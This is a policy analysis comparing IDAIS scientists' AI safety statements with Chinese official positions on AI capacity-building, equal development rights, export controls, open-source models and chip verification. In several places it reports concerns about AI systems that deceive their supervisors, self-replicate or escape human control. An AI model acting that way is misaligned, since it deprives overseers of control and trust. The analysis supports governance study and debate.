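The scientists' statements contain a few phrases about capacity and shared benefits. The texts from Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London do not claim that states have an equal right to develop AI, and they do not mention export controls or technology blocs. The same is true of the published summaries of the Shanghai statement. But the signatories propose restrictions of their own, such as making access to world markets depend on safety rules, and some of these are hard to reconcile with what Chinese officials say.

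### Capacity and shared benefits

The word "development" appears often in these statements. It nearly always means building AI systems, and it never refers to a country's economic progress.

In the 2023 Oxford statement, published by CHAI, the signatories named "global action, cooperation, and capacity building" as the key to managing AI's risks and letting humanity share its benefits. They did not say whose capacity they meant, but the rest of the statement suggests they were thinking mainly of the capacity to keep AI safe. They asked for a worldwide network of institutions for safety research and governance, and wanted "advances in safety shared widely". They did not ask anyone to share chips with countries that have little AI or to train engineers there.

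The Chinese version of the Oxford statement is a little closer to official language than the English. It uses *nengli jianshe*, the same term for capacity-building as the government's 2024 plan. It also refers to all humanity sharing the fruits of AI's development, where the English refers to humanity sharing in AI's "benefits". But it calls AI safety a common interest of the whole world, whereas the English calls it a "global public good". A year later, the Venice signatories used the standard Chinese term for a public good.

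The Beijing signatories went further than those at any other meeting in calling for AI's benefits to be shared. They wanted to stop the most dangerous technologies from spreading "while ensuring broad access to the benefits of AI technologies", according to the copy in the AGORA archive. They also wanted multilateral institutions to govern artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most mental work) "safely and inclusively", and to ensure that "benefits are shared broadly".

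A right to develop AI goes further than access to its benefits. A country has the benefits if its clinics can use a good model that a foreign company built and runs. That might satisfy the health ministry in the earlier example, but not a government that wants its own AI industry. The Global AI Governance Initiative claims a right both to develop and to use AI, and the Beijing statement covers at most the use.

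The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an obvious model for this kind of bargain, and its fourth article recognises its members' "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination. The Beijing signatories cited Cold War cooperation against nuclear catastrophe as a precedent, but their statement includes no similar provision.

The Venice statement does not mention AI's benefits or poorer countries. Its nearest equivalent to capacity-building is a proposal for Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development, according to AGORA. Laboratories in poorer countries could presumably apply, but the signatories wanted the research done around the world so that it would be independent, not to help those countries catch up.

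The Shanghai statement of July 2025 concerns AI systems that deceive people and might escape human control. The organisers' summary, in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists three recommendations: governments should require safety assurance from developers, countries should agree on verifiable red lines, and researchers should work on systems that are safe by design. The *Special Edition* from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, gives the same three. Gu (2025), in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*, also described the statement as being about alignment and human control. Gu was writing for Huanqiu, the website of the Chinese edition of Global Times, which would have had good reason to quote a line against American chip controls if the statement had contained one.

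Chinese ministers discussed very different problems in the same city a few days later. At a meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations, the science minister, Yin Hejun, called technological monopolies and AI divides major challenges, according to Concordia AI.

The London statement of April 2026 treats inequality between countries as a weakness in everyone's defences (full text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). The signatories warned that defences against AI-enabled attacks are "unevenly deployed across jurisdictions". They asked governments to invest in detecting and containing biological attacks, with particular attention to regions where weak biosecurity creates "shared vulnerabilities". An engineered disease that starts in a poor country can reach a rich one, so the rich country has its own reasons to help. This argument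 could justify giving a poor country a laboratory for tracking epidemics, but it doesn't strengthen that country's claim to a language model.

The London signatories also asked governments in "leading AI jurisdictions" to build up the capacity to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Capacity-building in China's official texts, by contrast, is for countries that lack AI. Where the English version of the statement describes the testing capacity as "domestic", the Chinese uses *zizhu*, meaning independent or self-directed, a word common in Chinese policy on technological self-reliance.

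Hardly anyone from the developing world outside China took part in the first four meetings. The signatory lists published by IDAIS show no institutions in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. By contrast, Brazil, Ethiopia and Zambia were among the countries that presented China's UN resolution.

### How the texts compare

The table covers the five statements and, for contrast, two of the official texts. "Request" marks a text that asserts the claim or calls for action on the theme. "Mention" marks one that only touches on the theme or deals with something close to it.

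| Text | Equal right of states | Capacity-building | Shared benefits | Export controls or blocs | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Request | Request | Request | Request | Request |
| UN resolution 78/311, 2024 | None ("equal opportunities" instead) | Request | Request | Mention | None |
| IDAIS-Oxford, 2023 | None | Mention | Mention | None | Request |
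| IDAIS-Beijing, 2024 | None | None | Request | None | Request |
| IDAIS-Venice, 2024 | None | None | None | None | Request |
| IDAIS-Shanghai, 2025 | None | None | None | None | Request |
| IDAIS-London, 2026 | None | Mention | None | None | Mention |

Excluding loss of control, 16 of the 20 table cells for the scientists' statements are empty. Only one of the other four contains a request, the Beijing signatories' call for institutions that would spread the benefits. None of the statements has an entry under equal rights or export controls.

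Some of these codes are debatable. The London statement gets a "mention" for capacity-building because its request concerns biosecurity rather than AI, and a stricter reader would put "none". It gets only a "mention" for loss of control because the signatories described this as a future danger, and their proposals address cyberattacks and biological misuse. The Shanghai row is based on summaries by the organisers and Concordia AI, so it could be missing a passing phrase like the one in the Oxford statement.

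The table also favours the officials, since four of its five themes are theirs. In a table with columns for independent audits, safety cases and deception by AI systems, the UN resolution would look as empty as the Venice statement does in this one. A single phrase also makes up a larger share of the Oxford statement, which has fewer than 500 words, than of a UN resolution.

The table also does not show direction. Its fourth column counts only statements about export controls and blocs, and leaves out other limits on trade, several of which the scientists proposed.

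### A condition on market access

The Beijing signatories wanted to enforce their red lines through trade. Governments would first agree on the red lines, such as a ban on AI systems copying themselves without human approval. Each country would then write matching requirements into its own law, and an international audit would check them. A country whose rules failed the audit would lose access to "global markets". The statement does not specify whether that country's companies would be unable to sell AI abroad, to buy chips and models, or both.

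The Venice signatories repeated the idea more cautiously, giving market access as one example of the "incentives and penalty mechanisms" that countries could use to hold each other to common standards. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprinted their recommendations, including this one.

If China failed such an audit, other countries would shut out Chinese AI, which is close to what Chinese officials call containment. Those officials could object that the UN resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory" business environment. But the proposal addresses several of their complaints about American controls. It applies the same rule to everyone, it is based on an international agreement, and an outside auditor decides who has complied. American companies would lose access too if US rules fell short. The proposal would be hard to call unilateral, and it resembles the "equal rules" that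 the Global AI Governance Initiative calls for.

Poor countries would be the most likely to fail such an audit, which tests whether a government has suitable laws and people who can apply them. The health ministry's country may have neither, even though nobody there is building dangerous AI. The market condition would therefore make help with governance urgent for such countries, but the signatories did not propose any. A Chinese diplomat could fairly call this a gap in the scientists' plan, not just a difference of emphasis.

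### Limits on what countries may build

The Venice signatories also said that in the longer term states should create an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". Such a regime would conflict more directly with a right to develop AI, because it would stop a country from building some models even for use within its own borders.

The earlier statements put the burden of proof on the developer. The signatories at Oxford wanted makers of the most advanced models to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross red lines. Stuart Russell said more bluntly in CHAI's announcement that developers who cannot show their approach is safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The Global AI Governance Initiative starts from the opposite presumption, that a country may develop AI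 and others need a good reason to obstruct it.

The scientists did not try to reconcile such limits with equal rights, or discuss whether a ban would favour the countries already ahead. They came closest with the word "inclusively" in the Beijing statement. For a developing country, the membership of the body that sets the limits would matter as much as the limits themselves.

### Open-source models

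Chinese officials promote open-source AI as a way to help poorer countries, whereas the scientists mostly discuss it as a safety problem. The Oxford signatories wanted compulsory registration for anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain capability level, "including open-source copies and derivatives". They also wanted governments to be able to shut down any system that crosses a red line, along with all its copies. If the health ministry had downloaded such a model, it would have to register the model and might have to shut it down.

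The London signatories proposed testing the models most capable of cyberattacks before release, and having developers delay wider access where necessary. They thought this especially important for open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download), because no one can reverse their release. They wanted a legal agreement to set out these rules, rather than voluntary promises. For biology, they proposed removing the most dangerous knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, because users can easily strip out safeguards that a developer adds later.

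These proposals would not affect most of the AI that poorer countries use. A model can translate medical advice or sort X-rays without being among the world's best at finding flaws in software. However, the statements from Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London set no numerical threshold, so it is impossible to say how many Chinese models would be above it, though more probably will be as those models improve.

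Chinese official texts on open source combine enthusiasm with some caution. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 includes an "open source compliance system" and safety guidelines for open-source communities, according to Concordia AI. The scientists are much more specific about what a developer would have to do before a release, and more willing to delay users' access.

### Who may use dangerous models

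The London signatories wanted to limit the most dangerous AI abilities to people whose identity and purpose have been verified. Security teams would get early access to a powerful model so they could fix their systems before attackers had it. Until better defences exist, only validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, would get abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon. This is a kind of non-proliferation, which the Beijing signatories had already asked for in general terms.

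The London proposal would decide access by identity and purpose, whereas the American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models excluded people by nationality. A security team at a Brazilian hospital could qualify as a "validated defender" under the London proposal, but the American order barred it.

So a Chinese official, for example, could support the scientists' access controls and still object to the American order. But the statement leaves the choice of validated users to developers "supported by governments". Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so those two governments could heavily influence which foreign hospitals and laboratories get access. The signatories did not propose a way for those refused access to appeal.

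### Checks built into chips

The Venice statement is the only one of the five known to propose a use for the chips themselves. If countries agree to limit dangerous training, each will want to know that the others are complying. The signatories suggested outside audits, software that logs activity, and "hardware-enabled mechanisms on AI chips". For instance, a chip might keep a tamper-resistant record of its use, which inspectors could compare with the training runs a country had declared.

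American companies design the best AI chips, so a Chinese official might reasonably worry that a feature meant for inspectors would also let the American government track the chips or turn them off. The signatories anticipated some of this distrust and asked for methods that protect privacy, with international teams to develop and stress-test them. Chinese engineers could then look for hidden functions before their government accepted the system.

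Verification might weaken the case for export controls. If the United States could check that a Chinese data centre was not training a dangerous model, it would have one less reason to block chip sales. The military reason would remain, and so would the commercial one for a government that wants to keep its lead. The signatories treated verification as a way to enforce safety agreements and did not connect it to the chip trade.

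The scientists did write one sentence about the rivalry behind that trade, asking states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", separate from "broader geostrategic competition on development of AI capabilities". They accepted the competition as a fact and did not judge how either side conducts it, so an American who supports chip controls and a Chinese official who wants them lifted could both have signed.

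Chinese officials evidently did not regard the proposals as hostile. When the scientists presented the Beijing statement, including its market condition, the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. This is an organiser's description of a private meeting, and it does not show what the officials thought of any particular proposal.

### The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

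Chinese scientists have also contributed to two larger projects, which have more room for questions about access. One is the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for technical research on AI safety. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* reports that more than 100 experts from eleven countries met in April 2025 to prepare the first edition, which deals only with general-purpose AI. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who signed three of the IDAIS statements, attended. He told Euronews (2025) that the result was a promising sign "in an era of geopolitical fragmentation", but did not blame any country for the fragmentation.

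Unequal access to AI is at most an implied research question in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Both give loss of control its own topic under risk assessment. The other topics there include testing methods, secure facilities for evaluation and the "downstream" impacts of AI, but not who has access to it. A study of countries without AI would fit best under downstream impacts, though a little awkwardly, because the other topics are about systems that people already have.

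Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence. Governments commissioned the series at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang are among the contributors.

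This series has treated unequal access as a risk. The January 2025 edition has a section on a global divide in AI research and development, alongside sections on jobs, privacy and the environment. It attributes the divide largely to the rising cost of building advanced systems, and warns that poorer countries may come to depend on the few that can afford to build them. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope and no separate section on the divide, though it still reports that people in some regions use AI far more than in others. A similar concern is behind China's capacity-building plans, but the report presents it as a finding about risk, not as a claim that states can make on one another.

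The scientists' emphasis on safety over capacity-building seems to be shared outside the IDAIS meetings and outside China. The organisers of an international dialogue on AI governance in summer 2026 received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. However, people who answer a consultation are not a representative sample.

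## Is the gap a division of labour between scientists and diplomats?

The gap is a division of labour only in a loose sense. Chinese scientists mostly keep to safety when they sign statements with foreign colleagues, but Chinese diplomats also address safety, and there is no record of the two groups agreeing on who should say what. Safety statements signed mainly by Western scientists also omit development and trade, so much of the gap probably comes from the type of document.

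### What a division of labour would require

The gap is a division of labour only if the scientists speak about technical risk, the diplomats speak about rights and trade, and each group accepts the other's part. The scientists would then leave out export controls because they trust the foreign ministry to raise them, not because they find them unimportant or were asked only about technical risk.

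If scientists and diplomats did divide the work, we would expect someone to have decided to keep trade out of the scientists' meetings. We would also expect some people to move between the two roles and the groups to be in contact, since otherwise neither could rely on the other. The two groups would also avoid contradicting each other in public.

### Keeping the rivalry out of the room

The closest thing to a documented decision is some advice to organisers. In October 2023, Guest and colleagues suggested that facilitators could explicitly ask participants to set aside broader disagreements, which they specified in a footnote as disagreements about the United States, China and the relationship between them. They called this a difficult trade-off, because those questions also matter. They also preferred a narrow scope, so that participants would have time to make progress.

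One of the three writers, Fynn Heide, had helped develop the first IDAIS meeting, held the same month, so at least one organiser thought the rivalry was often best kept out of the discussion. But this was general advice, and it does not show that anyone gave the instruction at an IDAIS meeting. It also applied to both American and Chinese participants, and nothing in it suggests that Chinese diplomats would take up the subjects the scientists left out.

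The Venice signatories went further and wanted governments to keep AI safety separate from their wider rivalry too. The Chinese government had not done so a few months earlier, at the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. The Chinese side objected there to American restrictions on China's AI sector, according to Geopolitechs. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, although the arms control department handles global AI governance. Geopolitechs took this as a sign that China saw the talks as mainly about relations with the United States.

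The separation was still only a proposal two years later, when *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended keeping export controls out of the renewed official talks.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) proposes a different division of labour. Governments would discuss national security matters, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping them from non-state groups. Meetings of scientists such as IDAIS could discuss how to use AI systems to improve AI safety. Both groups would discuss safety, and neither would be responsible for trade.

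### Signatories with official posts

Several signatories have worked for the Chinese state or advise it. The table combines IDAIS's signatory lists from the first four meetings with details from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

| Signatory | Official or advisory role | Statements signed |
|---|---|---|
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
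| Xue Lan | Adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet; chaired an advisory body for the science ministry | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Zeng Yi | Member of a national committee on AI governance | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Wei Kai and Hu Naying | Staff of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), under the industry ministry | Shanghai |

The overlap goes beyond a few individuals. Xue leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). In February 2026 its vice dean, Liang Zheng, served as the Chinese expert in a working group of the AI summit in India, and a colleague joined the Chinese delegation (Tsinghua I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026)). Vice-minister Chen Jiachang promoted the UN resolution on capacity-building in a speech at the same summit. Fifteen days later, Liang hosted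 Heide and other IDAIS organisers at the institute, and experts from CAICT also attended (Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026)).

These people also know the trade dispute well. Fu leads Tsinghua CISS, whose commentary on the renewed US–China AI dialogue discusses American sanctions and export controls. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing, had its own reason to object to export controls, since the United States had put it on an export blacklist by June 2025, according to Singer and colleagues. Ignorance therefore can't explain why the joint statements don't mention the dispute.

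But the fact that people with official ties took part does not show that anyone coordinated the message. An OECD official signed the Oxford statement, and an official of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed the Venice one. Someone with two roles may also say different things to different audiences without having agreed with anyone to divide the work.

### Meetings with officials

The groups are in contact, since participants took their Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials. The Beijing audience also included company heads such as Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In the week of the Shanghai meeting, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed its statement, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, with Andrew Yao also present.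 According to Concordia AI, Chen said Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety", but the official account does not specify which risks they discussed.

In both cities, the scientists finished their statement before they presented it. This looks more like scientists advising a government than officials assigning them a subject. Chinese institutions may have some influence earlier, since Heide visited Tsinghua six weeks before the London meeting, but there is no public evidence that officials set limits on any of the texts.

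R. David Edelman, a former American official, has taken part in a separate Track II dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he says such meetings let experts explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". Officials lack the time for long studies, so experts work on a problem early and governments later take what they want. This is a division of labour by stage rather than by subject. Deniability also means that an understanding between scientists and diplomats might leave no written trace, so the lack of a document is only weak evidence that no such understanding exists.

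### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the institution that comes closest to joining scientists and diplomats. In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced models. China presented CnAISDA as its equivalent at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

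Eight Chinese institutions founded it, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). They are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two institutes under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. People from all of them except the China Center for Information Industry Development have signed IDAIS statements. Unlike the others, that center has little connection to AI and coordinates industry bodies, including the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent the development side.

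CnAISDA has close but vaguely defined ties to the state. Fu Ying wrote at the launch that it had government support. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the state planning commission, became the first official to confirm this publicly, according to Concordia AI. CnAISDA says it represents China in dealings with foreign safety institutes. But Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that it had its own staff or budget, whereas Britain's institute had over 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. They think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions.

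The association's Chinese name puts development before safety, while its usual English name puts safety first. Singer and colleagues think this may be deliberate, to stress safety abroad and development at home. The difference may also be the result of loose translation, since Tsinghua I-AIIG's own English page about the launch, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), puts development first.

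A six-point initiative that CnAISDA shared in Paris is better evidence than CnAISDA's name. Several of the points, such as scientific consensus on red lines and early-warning thresholds for systems that could cause catastrophe, could come from an IDAIS statement. But the last point urges countries that lead in AI to help developing countries govern it, through cooperation on infrastructure, platforms for capacity-building and safety testing, and policy exchanges. The Chinese version makes clear that the aim is better *safety* governance. A poor country would need such help to pass the audits that the IDAIS-Beijing signatories proposed.

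When the scientists' own institutions wrote for a Chinese body with state backing, they addressed capacity-building themselves rather than leaving it to the diplomats. They left out export controls and the equal right to develop AI, and only alluded to "geopolitical tensions". The initiative therefore fits a division of labour on trade, but not on capacity-building.

### How far each group stays on its own side

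If there is a division of labour, only the scientists specialise, because Chinese officials regularly speak about safety too. In March 2025 Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, said that AI could open "Pandora's box", according to Singer and colleagues. Before the 2026 summit at which China and the United States agreed to restart AI talks, Xie said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to Concordia AI. In July 2026 Xi mentioned loss of control in a speech that also covered capacity-building and the overstretching of national security.

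The scientists have also partly crossed the supposed divide, by proposing that access to markets depend on safety rules. In the published accounts of their meetings, no official objects to this or to the limits they want on dangerous models. The lack of objections is what one would expect from a division of labour, but it is weak evidence of one. Officials can ignore a statement that binds no one, and scientists with state posts have good reasons not to criticise the foreign ministry in public, whether or not they have agreed to share the work.

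One public disagreement does involve an official theme, open-source models. In her article on CnAISDA's launch, Fu defended them against warnings from Yoshua Bengio, with whom she had already signed two IDAIS statements. She argued that openness makes problems easier to find, even if it also makes misuse easier. Five months later they both signed the Shanghai statement. People can evidently publish views that they leave out of a joint text.

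### What Western scientists leave out

Safety statements signed mainly by Western scientists have the same omission, which suggests that it doesn't reflect an arrangement within China. The 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, is a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several Chinese academics signed it, including Zeng Yi. It mentions neither trade nor development, but a one-sentence text has to omit nearly everything.

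The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines is a slightly better comparison. It asked governments for an international political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, according to The Verge Today. This demand does not concern access to AI or export controls. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety, presented such limits as the minimum for countries that cannot yet agree on what they want to do with AI. Capacity-building and trade are part of that larger disagreement, so a text on red lines has reason to leave them out.

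In October 2025 more than 1,000 experts and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* lists economic upheaval and threats to civil liberties among the risks they named. A safety statement can therefore go beyond technical dangers, but even this list does not include inequality between countries.

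Western signatories could have mentioned a trade policy of their own, since the American government defends its chip controls on security grounds. Neither the extinction statement nor the central demands of the other two include that defence. The split also appears outside this type of document. In the UN consultation that Brookings described, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first.

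### Caution, consensus and the guest list

Caution may also explain some of the silence. Guest and colleagues warned that officials might see a safety dialogue as an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy, and that close government ties may limit what Chinese participants can say. But repeating the foreign ministry's objection to export controls would be about the safest thing a Chinese participant could say at home. Caution better explains the silence of the Americans, whose critics could accuse them of helping a rival.

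The need for every signatory to agree explains more of the gap than a division of labour does. The Shanghai signatories included a researcher at Anthropic and two employees of a Chinese state institute. Some signatories would probably have refused to sign a statement that either condemned or defended chip controls. Leaving the subject out required no agreement with the foreign ministry to divide the work.

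The choice of participants also matters. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to invite people keen to work with others on AI safety. The Geopolitechs writer, who attended several discussions of AI governance in 2024, found that most Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI and the reach of American export controls. Such experts may seldom be invited to IDAIS, or may have little interest in attending.

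None of this fully explains the near-absence of capacity-building. The United States co-sponsored China's UN resolution on the subject, and few scientists from any country would refuse to sign a sentence supporting training for engineers in Ethiopia. The participants probably left it out because they had only a few days and had come to discuss catastrophes. CnAISDA's initiative shows that a sentence on capacity-building would have fitted easily into a safety text.

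## Do Chinese speakers change their message with the audience?

Chinese speakers change their message somewhat, mostly on export controls. Chinese officials and experts talk about helping poorer countries to almost every audience, including Western ones, so tact towards foreigners does not explain why the scientists say so little about it in their joint statements. When Chinese experts write for a Chinese sponsor, they still warn about loss of control, though often more briefly.

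If Chinese speakers adapted their message to their audience, both scientists and officials would play down development and trade when foreigners share the platform or sign the text, and raise them when speaking alone or for a Chinese host. The IDAIS statements, which scientists signed with foreign colleagues, fit this prediction. Three other cases still need checking: scientists writing without foreign partners, officials facing foreign counterparts, and officials issuing their own texts.

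### The initiative of the 16 societies

On 13 April 2026, 16 Chinese scientific societies issued an initiative on global AI governance. They drafted it together under the China Association for Science and Technology. The full text, which an association of science teachers reprinted in Chinese and English, begins by crediting the government's Global AI Governance Initiative. It then makes five groups of proposals:

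1. **Benefit.** AI research should serve all of humanity and respect differences in countries' histories, social systems and paths of development. Researchers should collect useful applications that others can copy.
2. **Safety.** AI must always remain under human control. Researchers should build ethics reviews into every stage of their work and use lawful data. They should study present risks, such as disinformation, privacy leaks and manipulated models, and also "potential systemic risks", namely loss of control, self-replication and autonomous escape. They should explore ways to monitor these risks and give early warning.
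3. **Fairness.** All countries have a right to take part equally in AI research and governance, and to choose policies that suit their conditions. The societies oppose technological hegemony, academic barriers, exclusive "small circles" and unreasonable monopolies. They want developing countries to have more influence over data, training and rules, and offer them capacity-building through joint research, joint training and shared platforms.
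4. **Cooperation.** Scientists should work across borders, help countries recognise one another's standards, and support the creation of an international AI governance body within the UN framework.
5. **Communication.** Societies should explain AI and its risks to the public, tighten ethical checks on publications, and share results openly where intellectual property and data security allow.

All three official themes appear in the group on fairness. The societies' version of the equal right is narrower than the government's, since it covers taking part in research and governance but does not mention developing and using AI in general. The societies mention loss of control only in a list of things to study, and they propose no red lines, tests that developers must pass or penalties. The emphasis is roughly reversed in the IDAIS statements, which include detailed limits on dangerous systems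 and only a few words about capacity-building.

The fifth IDAIS meeting opened in London four days after the initiative came out, according to Tsinghua AIR, and its participants wrote about cyberattacks and biological misuse. The two texts came so close together that a change in the political climate is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

The societies also had their own grievance. In late March, the China Association for Science and Technology and several societies had announced boycotts of a leading AI conference, Xinhua reports. The organisers had barred certain Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing an American sanctions list. "Academic barriers" probably refers to such cases. A Chinese computer scientist could sincerely object to them without prompting from the foreign ministry.

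The English version is slightly harsher than the Chinese. The societies "strictly oppose" hegemony and small circles in English but only "oppose" them in Chinese. If the message had been softened for foreign readers, the English wording would be weaker.

At least one person has links to both kinds of text. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua hosted the IDAIS organisers and later spoke in support of the initiative. Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* reports that he pointed to widening capability gaps between countries.

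### Reports for Chinese hosts

Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published a series of reports at the World AI Conference in July 2026. It works with "strong support from national and Shanghai authorities", according to the center's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026). Its guests that day included the UN's technology envoy and a Cameroonian minister. Chinese authors wrote the main reports but evidently expected foreign readers.

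*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao 2026) has the longest discussion of global governance. Yao and the Fudan team argue that export controls and technology alliances leave smaller countries less room to choose their own policies, and they describe American policy towards China as "alliance-based containment". They want North–South cooperation to move from selling equipment and running short courses to building lasting local capacity, a standard that many of China's own courses would not meet.

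The same report contains a long section on loss of control and on AI systems that deceive their supervisors. The team wants countries to agree on red lines for "unacceptable risks", such as failures of highly autonomous systems and AI-enabled attacks on power grids. Much of this would fit into an IDAIS statement.

Yao and colleagues also come close to recommending that speakers choose subjects to suit their audience. They write that shared technical tools, such as safety tests and incident-reporting systems, offer "a politically lower-sensitivity entry point" for international cooperation. They also recommend more Track II dialogue, partly because it carries less political risk. This advice is about where to begin, and they openly discuss the more sensitive subjects in the same report. But a Chinese scientist who followed it would talk to Americans about safety first and raise chips later.

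The English edition of a second Fudan report, *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), is worded slightly more softly for foreign readers. One heading gives "Escaping Technological Constraints and Rule Monopolies" as a motive for the BRICS countries to cooperate, while the same heading in the Chinese edition blames developed countries for these constraints and monopolies. A later English heading still refers to "suppression by some Western countries". Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) wrote a third report, on risk and ethics in an age of superintelligence, in Chinese, so the subject is evidently not just for Western visitors.

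Foreign participation does not always remove the official themes either. Zeng, Wang and colleagues wrote *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of a Chinese government event. Zeng Yi co-led the paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference, but contributors and commenters included academics from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia.

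The report says that some countries seek strategic advantage through "export controls and technological blockades", and criticises rules made by "small cliques". It has a section on every country's equal right to develop and use AI. Zeng and colleagues illustrate unequal access with an estimate that AI chips often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost developed countries, relative to income per person. They propose special AI development funds, and debt relief for countries that meet targets for building capacity. They also want governments to be able to jointly suspend hazardous research if AI threatens to escape human control.

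Having a foreign co-leader and foreign contributors therefore did not keep any of the three official themes out of the text. It is unclear how much say the foreign participants had over each sentence, though, and commenting on a draft is a weaker commitment than signing a short declaration.

### Zeng Yi, Xue Lan and Fu Ying in different settings

All three have signed IDAIS statements and have also spoken elsewhere, so we can compare what the same person says in different places.

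Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh issued another text together as co-chairs of AIR Net, a research network under an alliance of science organisations in the Belt and Road region. AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025) covers researchers' duties to think long-term, uphold ethics, advise governments and inform the public. It does not mention export controls, equal rights or even loss of control, and only the network's description of itself mentions capacity-building. The same two people led both projects, and both had hosts with close links to China, so the difference in content probably comes from the purpose of each text.

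Xue Lan helped draft the Venice proposals in 2024, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. In April 2026 he spoke at a meeting on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. All four speakers, including Zeng, argued that advanced AI could plausibly become uncontrollable, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

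Sanders asked Xue about the rivalry between the United States and China, which Xue had once called the elephant in the room. In his answer, which appears in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue disputed that the two countries were in a race, suggested that they work together on safety, and then proposed that they build AI capacity in the rest of the world. He called a world in which only a few countries and companies have powerful AI "frightening". He did not mention export controls, although the question gave him an obvious chance to do so.

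Xue signed a Venice statement that did not mention capacity-building, but he raised the subject himself before an American audience. If Chinese speakers change their message with the audience, that could explain the Venice statement, but not why he brought up capacity-building with Americans. It could also explain his silence on export controls, since a guest in the US Congress has good reason not to attack American policy.

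Fu Ying was less restrained in February 2025, when she shared a panel with Yoshua Bengio at an event during the Paris AI summit. In Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she cites the UN resolution on capacity-building and says that "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" have poisoned the atmosphere for cooperation. She calls geopolitical interference a third level of concern about AI safety, after the risks of applying AI and developing it. She warns that machines are more likely to gain the upper hand if countries use advanced AI against one another.

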